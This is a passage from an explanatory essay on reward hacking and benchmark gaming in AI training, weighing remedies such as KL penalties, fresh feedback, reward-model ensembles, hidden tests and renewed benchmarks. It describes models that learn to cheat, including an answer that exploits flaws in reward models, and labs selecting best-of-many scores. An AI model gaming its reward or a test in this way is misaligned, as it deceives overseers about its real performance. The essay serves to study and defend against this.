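Speed and scale make the developer's problem harder. A teacher may try a handful of ways to raise scores in a year, whereas a computer can generate 60,000 answers to one question and pick the best. Whatever a model learns in training is also present in every copy of it. In Chicago, investigators could compare cheating classrooms with honest ones. When a model has learned to cheat, there are no honest copies to compare it with, so comparison with earlier versions becomes more important.

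### What the remedies can do

Limiting drift is the most common safeguard, but Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though they thought this might depend on their settings. The rule from Aouad and colleagues at least gives developers a way to decide when to stop. KL divergence is a crude measure of danger because a model can change a lot in ways that don't matter, such as its choice of greeting, while a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

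Collecting fresh feedback during training attacks the cause more directly, because the new comparisons cover the answers that the model gives now. If a developer splits the drift $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model at each one, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \ln k.$$

With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$, $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, one reward model gives a gain of about 3.1 and four successive ones give about 7.2. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming, without testing, that each stage works as well as the first. Fresh feedback also does not correct errors that people keep making, such as preferring a confident tone.

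Several reward models can check one another. Suppose three of them score three answers to the same question.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Wrong, but exploits a flaw in two models | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Padded with needless detail | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8 |

Choosing between the first two answers by average score gives the wrong one, but choosing by lowest score gives the right one. A cautious rule can therefore remove errors on which the models disagree. Neither rule helps against the padded answer, because all three models score long answers too highly. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors likewise found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Combining models that differed from the earliest stage of training helped more than combining models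 that differed only in the last stage.

Hidden tests protect benchmarks against memorised answers. Artificial Analysis raised the hidden share of its index from 20% to 45% in 2026. But a hidden test also becomes less reliable if laboratories use it repeatedly. Suppose a laboratory has 20 equally good versions of a model, each with an independent 70% chance of solving each of 500 hidden tasks. The best of the 20 will score nearly 74% on average, and a laboratory that publishes only that score will seem to have made progress.

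Keeping a test secret also makes it harder to audit. Outsiders could question the hidden requirements in SWE-Bench Pro partly because its tasks were public. One compromise is for an independent body to hold the tasks, limit how often each laboratory can submit a model, and publish the tasks after retiring them.

Renewing the tests deals with both leaks and tasks that have become too easy, but it breaks the series, so this year's scores cannot be compared directly with last year's. Statistical offices handle a similar break in a price index by calculating the old and new versions side by side for a period and linking them. Benchmark makers could do the same by running a few older models on every new test, which would cost little compared with training a model.
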